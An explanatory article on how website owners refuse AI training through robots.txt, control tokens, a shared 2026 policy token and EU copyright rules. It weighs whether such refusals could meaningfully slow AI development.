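# Limiting public data to slow AI training: opt-outs, withdrawal campaigns and their limits

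## The case for slowing AI by withholding public data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their general knowledge from text that people have put on the public web. Many website owners now refuse this use of their pages, mostly because of money, control or server bills. A smaller number of people want AI development itself to slow down, and some of them see refusal as a way to slow it. They argue that if developers can gather less text, their next models will come later or be weaker.

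Owners can refuse to let their content be used for AI training in several ways, which public discussion often confuses. An owner can publish an opt-out signal, a machine-readable request not to train on the content. The signal doesn't prevent copying, so without a law or technical barrier behind it, it works only to the extent that developers choose to respect it. Where a law gives effect to the request, as EU copyright law does, it becomes a rights reservation. An owner can also set up an access block, a technical barrier such as a server rule or a login that keeps the copying program from receiving the page.

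### From web page to model

Developers train a model in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. They measure this text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. During pretraining, the model receives a passage and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then calculates an error, called the loss, as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages, which train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, rely far less on web text.

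Developers want this much text because adding more has improved their models. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, traces the practice to university researchers who found, after decades of work, that larger and more diverse datasets made better models.

Developers usually get web pages for training a model through a crawler, a program that automatically copies pages and follows their links to find more. A compliant crawler first checks the site's robots.txt, a public file where the owner specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. Some developers run their own crawlers, but many others start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that anyone can download. Much of the raw archive is menus, advertisements, spam and repetition, so engineers extract the readable text, sort it by language, and remove duplicates and low-quality pages to produce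 a corpus. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an English corpus of roughly 156 billion tokens that Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, draws on 96 editions of the archive and contains about 15 trillion tokens. A developer mixes such web text with books, computer code and other material, converts the mixture into tokens and starts pretraining.

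According to notes from a talk, posted on the blog The Laboratorium, nobody crawls the web for themselves "unless they're really big and have a lot of good programmers". Many sites hide their content behind links and buttons, and extracting it takes code written for each site. The speaker added that new datasets heavily remix old ones. A refusal that Common Crawl respects therefore also affects developers the site's owner has never heard of. However, remixing also keeps old copies of the data in circulation.

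### What the refusers want

Publishers' usual grievance is payment. Search engines also copied their pages, but they sent readers back, and sites earned advertising money from the visits. The Star's *As AI data scrapers sap websites' revenues, some fight back* (2025) reports the complaint that AI crawlers take the content and break that bargain. In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare, which handles more than a fifth of internet traffic, announced a measure against AI crawlers that have neither the owner's permission nor a payment agreement. SpaceDaily reports that the measure reaches more than ten million websites. It also mentions TollBit, a start-up that offers news publishers tools to block crawlers and to earn money from them.

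Other people want a say over how their work is used, whether or not they are paid. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study of creators' defences against AI crawlers, surveyed artists and found that 175 (96%) would use a tool that blocked AI crawling. Only 6 of 182 had used robots.txt, so the number of refusals on the web is a poor guide to how many people would like to refuse.

The oldest complaint about crawlers is the load they put on servers. *Resisting the crawl* (2025), an informal history, traces robots.txt to an email thread in which site owners and crawler developers agreed on the file because early crawlers were clogging servers and slowing connections for human visitors. *Crawlers At The Gate*, a newsletter piece, describes the same problem with AI crawlers, whose visits can surge at small sites unprepared for the traffic.

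An owner who wants to slow AI might write the same line in robots.txt as a publisher who wants payment, a site with an overloaded server, or an artist who wants to be asked first. But they would respond differently to an offer. The publisher will sign a licence, the site may accept a slower crawler or a bulk download, and the artist may agree if asked. For someone who wants to slow AI, each of these settlements is a loss, except to the extent that the fee or the extra work holds the developer back. Most refusals are thus open to bargaining, and it would be a mistake to count them as support for a slowdown.

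### Who wants withholding to slow AI

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material. It says this helps with copyright issues, slows growing inequality and "slows down progress towards superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. PauseAI does not explain how the ban would slow that progress or estimate by how much. It lists the ban under "other measures". Its main demand is a treaty that would prohibit training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, without a guarantee of their safety. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that training requires.

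The activist Remmelt Ellen gives data a larger role. In *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* he says AI needs data, work, uses and hardware to grow, and calls for restrictions on all four. To restrict data, he suggests funding lawsuits by creative workers and privacy advocates and, in the long run, banning machines from taking in data from people without their "free express consent". He thinks groups with very different worldviews, acting in parallel, could pause AI indefinitely, though he grants that it would be hard. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, he wrote nine of the twenty posts in a late-2024 listing under the topic *Slowing Down AI*, including "Leverage points for a pause".

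An older question on the same forum, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?*, from the time of the image generator DALL-E 2, contains the simplest version of the argument. The questioner argued that if extra time for safety research is valuable, so is anything that reduces AI capability, and that a licensing requirement would severely cut the data available to language models. The questioner proposed funding artists' lawsuits against OpenAI in the hope of setting a precedent.

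Most people who want to slow AI propose measures other than withholding data. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom belongs to PauseAI, design a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

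*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) did much to open the debate over slowing AI. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had put great effort into making it safe but had hardly considered delaying it. She used "slowing" to mean any of three things: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, shifting effort from risky work to other work, or halting certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She argued that such restraint would not be radical, since nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research have all moved more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. Her list of possible measures includes persuading researchers and funders to stop, publishing fewer results, and reducing the supply of computing power, but it does not mention training data.

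### Five conditions

For withheld web text to delay the most capable models, five things have to hold together:

1. Developers obey the refusals, or somebody enforces them.
2. The refusals cover enough valuable text.
3. Developers do not already hold that text.
4. Models come out worse without it.
5. Developers cannot make up the loss cheaply.

Whether developers comply with a refusal depends on the form it takes. An opt-out signal relies on the developer's policy, a rights reservation on courts and regulators, and an access block on whether crawlers can get around it. To slow AI, refusals must also bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, in every country where they work. Respondents to the licensing question raised both problems early on. One doubted that American copyright law would forbid training on public data, and another expected groups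 outside the United States to gain the advantage.

The effect of withholding data depends on the data's value as well as its volume. A developer whose filters already remove spam would lose nothing if a million pages of it vanished from the web, but losing a few thousand sites with careful reporting or technical discussion might matter a good deal. This is true whether owners act separately or join a data strike, in which they coordinate to withhold or delete data to put pressure on a company that depends on it.

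One reply to the licensing question said the whole idea came much too late because the copies already existed. This objection applies to everything crawled before an owner refused, but not to text that hasn't been written yet, so its strength depends on how much a developer needs new text.

Researchers can test whether withholding pages makes a model worse by training two models, identical except that only one has the pages in its corpus, and comparing their losses or test scores. The amount of text removed may not predict the effect, because the same information can appear in many places on the web. A fact in one newspaper's withheld archive may also be on fifty other pages.

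Even if a developer loses useful data, it may be able to make up for the loss easily. It could buy a licence, switch to methods that need less human text, or use synthetic data, which is generated by a model. In *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?*, a forum discussion of copyright suits, one respondent expected the suits to speed AI up very slightly by pushing developers towards simulated data. The respondent compared this shift to the step from AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that learned partly from human games, to AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself.

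These conditions multiply, so a campaign can do very well on one of them, such as coverage, and still change very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owners of 40% of the useful text on the web refuse to let developers train on it, that developers respect the refusals for half of that text, and that they already hold three quarters of that half. Developers would then be missing 40% × 1/2 × 1/4, or 5%, of the useful text. If its absence would delay a developer by two months, and substitutes recovered three quarters of that time, about two weeks of delay would remain. If developers already held all of the text, there would be no delay, even if twice as many sites refused.

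The multiplication is only a rough guide, because the conditions affect one another. Owners of valuable text may be the most likely to refuse, which would make a given share of refusals have a larger effect, but wider refusal also gives developers a stronger reason to invest in substitutes. A weak condition doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Grace notes that people arguing about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as no delay at all and any rule that misses some projects as worthless, whereas "[t]hings in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities".

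### Whether a slowdown would be desirable

Even if all five conditions hold, the result could be unwelcome, so the value of the delay needs its own argument. Grace argues that extra time is useful to many people at once. During a delay, safety research and policy work continue, relations between states change, and public opinion can shift quickly. She thinks huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but that even this could be worthwhile. She tentatively concludes that some near-term attempts to slow AI are a good idea.

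A standard objection to slowing AI is that it is an arms race, so if careful developers hold back, reckless ones will get there first. This seems to apply to data refusals, because they most hinder the developers who respect them. Grace responds with a simple game. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons and the better-armed side takes ten from the other, so each player does best to build. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, against 0 if both sides abstain. If the other side builds, joining in yields −6 and abstaining −10. Each player does best to match the other, so mutual restraint is stable once each side expects it. Grace notes that her figures are made up, and they show only that racing is not automatically the right response. The game suggests that a data restriction is much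 easier to defend if it binds all the leading developers than if it binds only the scrupulous ones.

*Web Data Diminishes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a fear that soon only wealthy developers will be able to afford timely, high-quality web data. Such scarcity could reduce competition without slowing the leading developers. Grace tentatively expects obstacles in general, even poorly targeted ones, to slow AI on balance. Matthew Barnett, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, objects that limits on data are poorly targeted and may hinder the work of making AI safe.

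Some critics reject the goal of a pause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, would rather make incremental changes to the current course than stake so much on a decisive intervention. In the discussion of a rejoinder, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one participant argues that because a pause is such a big thing to ask for, it will probably be substantial if it happens at all. That argument doesn't extend to withholding data, which owners can do one site at a time and which can succeed yet delay AI by only two weeks.

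## Signals that refuse AI training

Owners who want to keep a site out of AI training usually start with robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the file in 1994, and crawler operators followed it only as an informal convention until 2022. That year the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, RFC 9309, by Koster and three Google employees. Koster designed the file to keep crawlers away from parts of a site. Owners now also use it to object to what companies do with pages after copying them, but the file has no terms for expressing that objection.

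### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The file sits at a fixed address at the top of the site and consists of groups. Each group opens with a User-agent line, which names a crawler, and continues with Allow and Disallow rules, each followed by the beginning of a path. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The asterisk covers every crawler that no other group names. GPTBot is the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. The company published instructions for refusing it with little fanfare, as ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler* recounts. Suppose GPTBot finds a link to a page on this site, /news/flood. If it follows the standard, it goes through these steps:

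1. It downloads robots.txt, or uses a copy that it saved within the last 24 hours.
2. It looks for a group with its own name. Here it finds one, so it disregards the asterisk group completely.
3. It compares the page's path with the rules in that group. The longest matching rule wins, and Allow wins a tie.
4. /news/flood matches only "Disallow: /", so GPTBot skips the page. /press/awards matches both rules, but "Allow: /press/" is longer, so GPTBot fetches it.

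A new AI company's crawler would have no group under its own name, so the rules under the asterisk would apply and it could fetch everything outside /drafts/. Owners who list AI crawlers one by one therefore refuse only the ones they have heard of. They could put "Disallow: /" under the asterisk instead, but this would also refuse any search engine they forgot to exempt. If a site has no robots.txt, the standard lets crawlers fetch anything on it.

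The server does not enforce these rules. If GPTBot requested /news/flood anyway, an ordinary server would send it the page. RFC 9309 states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". Participants at an Internet Architecture Board (IAB) workshop likewise grouped robots.txt with terms of service as declarative mechanisms, as opposed to active ones such as paywalls.

### What crawlers collect pages for

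AI companies fetch web pages for three main purposes, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a different name for each. ClaudeBot collects text for training, Claude-SearchBot gathers pages for a search index, and Claude-User fetches a page when a user's request to Claude requires it.

An owner who only wants to slow AI development has to refuse only ClaudeBot and its equivalents at other companies. Training changes a model's internal numbers, whereas a page that Claude-User fetches merely goes into the model's input for one answer. Publishers may care more about the answers, because a reader who gets one from a chatbot may never visit the site. Most recent licensing deals between publishers and technology companies centre on this use, according to Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*

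Robots.txt works least well against fetches that a user requests. Google says that its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect the file when they crawl automatically, but that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it because a person asked for the page. According to Google's *Changelog*, the company added Google-Agent to the user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. It serves AI agents that browse the web and carry out tasks for users.

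A site owner who allows crawling for search but refuses it for AI training also has to trust the company to name its crawlers honestly and to keep pages collected for search out of its training corpus. With Google, the owner can't separate the two purposes by crawler name, because the same crawlers collect pages for both.

### Control tokens

No separate crawler gathers web pages for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. To let owners refuse this use alone, Romain (2023), in *An update on web publisher controls*, announced Google-Extended. The owner writes it in robots.txt as though it were a crawler:

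```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Google-Extended is a control token, a name that exists only so that site owners can attach rules to it. Digiday and Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* both describe it as a crawler, but no program by that name visits websites, and Google states in its documentation that the token has no user agent of its own. If an owner uses the token to refuse, Googlebot still fetches the pages, but Google undertakes not to train future Gemini models on them or use them for grounding in its Gemini apps and its Vertex AI cloud service. Grounding means giving a model relevant text from the search index while it composes an answer.

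An ordinary crawling rule can't separate search from AI training. If a site's owner disallows Googlebot, Google gets no new text from the site for training, but Google Search can't read the pages either, so the site loses most of its visitors from the largest search engine. Disallowing Google-Extended avoids that loss because, as PPC Land notes, it doesn't affect whether the site appears in Search or how it ranks. But owners can't check whether Google complies, because a visit from Googlebot looks the same in the server's log whether or not Google later trains on the page.

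Google-Extended also doesn't cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features in Google Search. In March 2026 Google told Britain's competition regulator that it was developing a separate control for them. By June the regulator had imposed a binding requirement and Google was launching the control as a test. Google released it worldwide in August. A site owner who wants to avoid Google's AI but stay in its search results now has to maintain two settings.

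Microsoft's Canel, in *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, told website owners to add the NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE tags to the code of individual pages to limit what Bing's chatbot could do with those pages. An owner who wanted to refuse every large developer therefore had to learn a different method for each and keep up with changes.

### Attempts at a common language

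Several groups have designed signals that let website owners specify permitted uses directly, for every company at once. Without such a signal, according to Cloudflare (2025), owners had to either leave their pages open and risk unwanted uses or put them behind a login and lose much of their audience. The main proposals differ in how much an owner can express and in why a developer might comply.

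| Signal | What an owner can express | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep (Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol) | Yes or no to all text and data mining, with a link to licence terms | EU copyright law, which recognises machine-readable reservations |
| ai.txt | Preferences on training, scraping, indexing and caching; licence terms; rules for particular crawlers | An individual's proposal |
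| Content Signals | Separate choices for search, AI answers and AI training | Cloudflare, which offers it to its customers |
| Really Simple Licensing | Licence terms, including a price for crawling | Developers' willingness to accept the terms |
| AIPREF Content-Usage | Yes or no to AI training, for a whole site, a section or a single page | An unfinished IETF standard |

Even ai.txt is not a settled name or format. The start-up Spawning used the name for a file in 2023, and the IETF's *AI.TXT*, a draft from June 2026, proposes a different one.

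Content Signals let a site owner welcome search engines and refuse AI training in a single line of robots.txt, which the older rules can't do, but a more expressive signal isn't necessarily more effective. John Mueller of Google said in 2026 that as far as he knew no crawler or language model used the line, and that it "just adds bloat", Search Engine Roundtable reported. Mueller can speak with authority only about Google, but Google's disregard for the signal makes it useless against one of the largest developers. Publishers also had doubts. They "still want more bite against bots", according to the headline of Digiday's *Cloudflare updates robots.txt for the AI era*.

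Really Simple Licensing turns a refusal into an offer, and a developer that pays the price can train on the text.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, has the best claim to produce a real standard. It divided the job between two documents. One defines the uses that an owner can permit or refuse, and its latest version is Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. The other explains how to attach such a preference to a web page. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new line for robots.txt, Content-Usage:

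```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /private/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler uses the Allow and Disallow rules to decide whether to fetch a page. If it does, the Content-Usage rules determine what its operator may do with the copy. On this site, crawlers may fetch everything outside /private/, but operators may train only on pages under /press/. A server can also send "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in a header, the technical information that precedes each page it delivers.

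This design limits owners in two ways. A crawler applies the preference that was in force when it fetched the page, so a changed preference takes effect only after the crawler has fetched both the new robots.txt and the page again. Also, a page that crawlers may not fetch carries no preference. An owner who blocks every crawler has therefore stated no preference about training, which matters if a copy reaches a developer some other way.

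The proposal stalled, and its October 2025 version expired in May 2026. That August, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* reported no known deployment beyond the designers' own demonstrations. The working group had put the proposal aside to finish the vocabulary.

### The policy token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, submitted a simpler design to the IETF. On the same day OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour it. Kelley's draft needs no new kind of rule. It extends the idea behind Google-Extended to every company that cares to join, by reserving a crawler name that belongs to no crawler:

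```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls the name a policy token. This example refuses AI training on the whole site except the press kit. The draft uses the AIPREF vocabulary's definition of training, which is using content to change the learned parameters, or internal numbers, of a generative AI model. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains that the definition excludes models that only classify or rank things.

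Under the policy token, "Disallow" asks the operator not to train on a page, much as it does under Google-Extended, whereas in a group that names a real crawler it asks that crawler not to fetch the page. Some news coverage missed this difference, including Infobae's *Los sitios web podrán prohibir en un solo paso* (2026), which relied on The Verge and reported that the four companies would keep their AI crawlers off sites that use the token. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes Kelley, who writes in the draft that the token "is not a directive for crawling behavior", and Microsoft, which says its settings "govern use of content, not crawl access". A crawler that collects pages only for training may skip the ones it can't use, but it doesn't have to, so a site with an overloaded server can't rely on the token to reduce crawling.

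The asterisk never includes the policy token. If it did, millions of old rules about crawling would have become statements about training. Every robots.txt file published before the draft therefore counts as expressing no shared preference, even if its owner had refused twenty AI crawlers by name. Those rules still apply to the crawlers they name, but the owner has to add the new group to reach any other company that adopts the token.

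#### What each company promised

Engadget reported that Anthropic already supports the token, but Kelley told the working group's mailing list that extending support to all of the company's services would take some time.

OpenAI promises to support the token "in the coming months" and says the token will not replace its existing controls. It hasn't said what it will do if a site's GPTBot rule contradicts the token. Its pledge covers "foundational generative AI training", which TechRadar considers narrower than Kelley's definition. If OpenAI means only pretraining, it could still use text covered by a refusal in later stages of training.

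In early 2027, Google aims to start treating sites that refuse training through the token as if they had also refused Google-Extended, unless they mention Google-Extended themselves. Those sites will also be excluded from grounding in the Gemini apps, losing any citations and clicks they might have received there. Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training while keeping grounding. A site can refuse training through the token but exempt Google by allowing Google-Extended.

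Microsoft has the firmest date, 1 February 2027. The token will govern training, and a separate new tag on each page will govern grounding. Owners can also set the training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt. But Microsoft will stop treating NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE as AI preferences after 1 March 2027. InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft allows training unless an owner refuses, so an owner who refused with those tags years ago and never hears of the change may lose that refusal.

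Meta called the common signal "an important step" but did not promise to honour it, and the four companies that did include neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Still, no earlier signal had comparable backing. The token would constrain three leading developers of frontier models at once (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), which partly answers the worry that refusals mostly hinder the most scrupulous developer. The companies' promise is voluntary, though, and Kelley's draft lets private agreements override the token, so a publisher that refuses everyone can still sell its archive to one developer.

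The promise also covers only future collection. If a developer copied a page in 2024, adding the token in 2027 doesn't oblige it to remove the page from its corpus.

#### Objections from publishers

SPUR, a coalition of publishers that develops AI standards, objects to how the companies proceeded. Alex Springer, its technical lead, told Digiday that the IETF exists so that individuals can reach consensus in public. He argued that the companies were trying to "force a new de facto standard" by announcing support for an unreviewed draft, and that this standard gives publishers less than they need. The draft's formal status supports his point about consensus. Kelley submitted it as an individual, the IETF hasn't endorsed it, and it lapses on 3 May 2027 unless he renews it. Kelley intends to propose the design to the working group as a change to the Content-Usage draft, so the group may yet review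 it. But by then three of the largest companies on the web may have built it into their systems, which would make it hard for the group to choose anything else.

Springer also complains that the companies treat content as fair game for training until its owner objects, and he wants them to ask for direct permission first. Strictly, Kelley's draft doesn't equate silence with consent, since a missing token means no preference either way. The companies decide what to do in that case, and Microsoft has said that it will train on the content. This default probably affects how much text developers can use more than the wording of any signal does, because most owners will never edit the file.

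Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at the media company Raptive, told Digiday that the token is "window dressing". He pointed out that none of the companies has promised not to buy data from third parties that ignore refusals, or not to use open archives such as Common Crawl. He expects them to get the same text "through a different mechanism".

### When someone else reposts the article

Even if every crawler obeys every signal, a developer can still collect refused text from copies on other sites. Suppose a journalist publishes an article on her own site and uses the policy token to refuse training there. An aggregator later reposts the full text, and its robots.txt doesn't mention the token. A compliant crawler records the refusal on her site, and the developer leaves that copy out of its corpus. The same crawler finds no preference on the aggregator's site and collects the article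 there, so the developer trains on it without having ignored any signal.

The token fails here because a robots.txt rule applies only to paths on one site, so it can't cover copies of an article posted elsewhere. Copyright applies to the article wherever the text appears, so the journalist may have a legal claim over the repost. But the crawler receives no notice of that claim from the site it visits, and she can't edit that site's robots.txt.

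The other signals have the same weakness. A server sends the Content-Usage header along with a page, so text copied from the page doesn't include it. A tag in the page's code is also lost when somebody pastes the words into a new page. This can happen without theft. A newspaper may license an article to a news portal, or a reader may quote most of it on a forum, and the portal or forum then decides which signal the copy carries.

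People who write on a forum or blogging platform usually can't edit its robots.txt, so the platform's decision to allow or refuse AI training applies to their writing whether or not they agree with it.

The duplicate removal that developers already do can make no difference to a repost, or even favour it. If the developer discards pages with a refusal before removing duplicates, only the reposted copy remains in the corpus. To honour the journalist's refusal everywhere, the developer would have to keep her page as a reference and delete every close match from the corpus. The policy token would allow this, because it lets crawlers fetch the page, and comparing texts doesn't change a model's parameters. If she had blocked crawlers altogether, the developer would have no original to compare with. None of the four companies is reported to have promised to remove copies this way.

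Illyes and Thomson mention two ways to tie a preference to the work itself. One is to embed it in the file, so that each copy of the file includes it. This is feasible for images and some documents, but every format would need its own method, and plain text has no standard place for a preference. Even if it did, anyone who copied the words into another file would lose the preference. The other way is a registry, a database that links a preference to an identifier for the work and to the person who declared it. A developer could then check a text against the registry wherever it found the text.

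A registry would need a way to identify an article after cuts, edits or translation, and to resolve competing claims to it. Developers would also have to check every page they collect against it, including pages from archives and data vendors. Without a registry or something similar, location signals will probably fail most often for the most widely shared text, because a popular article has many copies on sites whose owners never refused anything, while an obscure page may exist only at the address where its author refused.

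## The legal force of a refusal

The four companies that promised to honour the policy token can stop doing so, and a site owner then has no remedy unless the law provides one. In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can make it unlawful to copy a page for AI training, but in the United States the same line in robots.txt changes a developer's legal position very little.

### Article 4 of the EU copyright directive

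A developer copies a page when its crawler downloads it, and again when engineers clean the text and add it to a corpus. Copyright law reserves copying to the rightholder, usually the author or a publisher, so the developer needs either permission or an exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, or automated analysis that looks for patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rightholders can't opt out of it. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works they have lawful access to, unless the rightholder has reserved that use.

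To opt out under Article 4(3), rightholders must ensure that their works are "expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (quoted in *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda's 2026 study of opt-outs in five EU countries). A developer that wants to copy a newspaper's articles in the EU for commercial training needs a licence if the newspaper has made a valid reservation, but may copy them without paying if the newspaper has done nothing.

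Legislators wrote Article 4 before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers disagree on whether it covers training language models. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a corpus but not those it makes during training. The court also held that a model contains a copy of any text it has memorised. On this view, a developer could need a licence even for works whose owners never opted out.

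A year later Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, came to a different conclusion in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had brought against Google over the use of its articles in Gemini. Szpunar accepts in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training involves copying. But he thinks Article 4 in principle permits it if the developer has lawful access and the rightholder has not appropriately reserved their rights, as the law firm Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains.

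*Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the Court follows most such opinions and should rule within months. The ruling may still leave open the question of training, which Szpunar advised the judges not to answer because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group, replied in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of use, since publishers can't see what developers collect. Owners can do little to enforce a reservation in court if they can't show that anybody ignored it.

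### Enforcement under the AI Act

Copyright also applies country by country, so a developer that does all its copying in American data centres can argue that it copied nothing in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses this by regulating any provider that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, a category that includes large language models. Article 53(1)(c) requires these providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3). A recital, which explains the law but isn't itself binding, adds that this duty applies wherever the training took place.

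Providers have had this duty since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and require a provider to correct a breach. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. These measures don't stop a company from training a model elsewhere, but the risk of losing European customers would give it a strong reason to comply.

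The Commission supervises a provider's policy as a whole. The Act's recitals rule out checking the training data work by work, so if a developer takes a page despite a reservation, the page's owner still has to sue. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, and in its template the Commission asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by volume of content. A big newspaper may appear on such a list, but a small blog probably won't. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission's guidelines don't require retraining where that is impossible.

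A voluntary code of practice spells out the copyright duty in more detail. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Lawenda notes that signing doesn't prove compliance with copyright law and that reservations in other appropriate forms remain effective. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which protocols developers should recognise, but it had published no list by October 2026. The Commission can fine companies for disregarding valid reservations, although nobody has settled what form a valid reservation must take.

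### What counts as a valid reservation

The most important ruling on this point concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit, built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which developers later used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In doing so, LAION copied the photograph from the website of an image agency that had reserved its rights in ordinary prose. Kneschke sued, and in 2024 the lower court in Hamburg remarked, without having to decide the point, that such prose might be machine-readable.

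On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that a reservation in natural language didn't count as machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. As the claimant, Kneschke had to prove that machines could read the reservation at that time, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Germany* (2026).

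photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) notes that the judges expressly left open what an owner has to do today to opt out. They described the requirement as open to any technology and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. As language models get better at reading terms of service, their developers will find it harder to argue that machines can't read them. The European Publishers Council also finds support in Szpunar's reasoning for reservations written in prose, though as a lobby it has an interest in that reading.

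Courts elsewhere have reached different results. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* contrasts the Hamburg judgment with a Dutch and a Danish one, and Lawenda adds a Hungarian case.

| Court | Form of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | robots.txt that excluded only certain AI crawlers | Not sufficient |
| Budapest Court of Appeal, December 2024 | robots.txt, in a dispute over search indexing | Accepted as a machine-readable objection |
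| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | Ban on scraping or mining in a policy on a public web page | Could be sufficient |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg, December 2025 | Prose on an image agency's website | Not sufficient for copying in 2021 |

Only the Hamburg case was about data for AI training. The Amsterdam ruling may matter most to ordinary site owners, because many of them refuse by listing crawlers one at a time. If other courts follow it, an owner who has listed GPTBot and four other crawlers may have made no valid reservation. A signal that specifies a use, such as the policy token or TDMRep, should be safer, although no court has yet ruled on the token.

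National laws add to the uncertainty. Poland requires a machine-readable format with metadata, Germany recognises an online reservation only if it is machine-readable, and Slovakia prescribes no form, although courts must interpret its law in line with the directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, the date announced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The court was due to rule on 17 December, according to the headline of Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

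The Hamburg judges also gave LAION a second defence. They accepted it as a non-commercial research organisation, so it falls under the exception that applies even when rightsholders have reserved their rights. AG Bildkunst, which represents picture-makers, called the judgment a set of instructions for getting around copyright, because a non-profit can collect works whose owners have refused and companies can then use them. photoscala reports that the court even classed later use by commercial AI companies as applied research. That reasoning could greatly weaken Article 4. However, LAION's dataset consists of links and captions, so a company that trains on it must download the images again and still has to justify its own copies.

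### Whether a platform's default counts

Many site owners did not choose the refusal their site displays. Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops, presets its shops to allow search and disallow AI training, though merchants can change the setting. Lawenda found that vendor defaults like this one account for 15% to 78% of opt-outs on the five national webs he examined. He considers it an open legal question whether they count as refusals.

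The doubt comes from the words "expressly reserved by their rightholders". A merchant who has never seen the setting has not expressly reserved any rights, and Shoptet doesn't own the merchant's product descriptions. The merchant may not own them either, if a manufacturer or a freelance writer supplied the text. A developer could argue that the line in robots.txt reflects Shoptet's policy rather than a decision by any rightholder.

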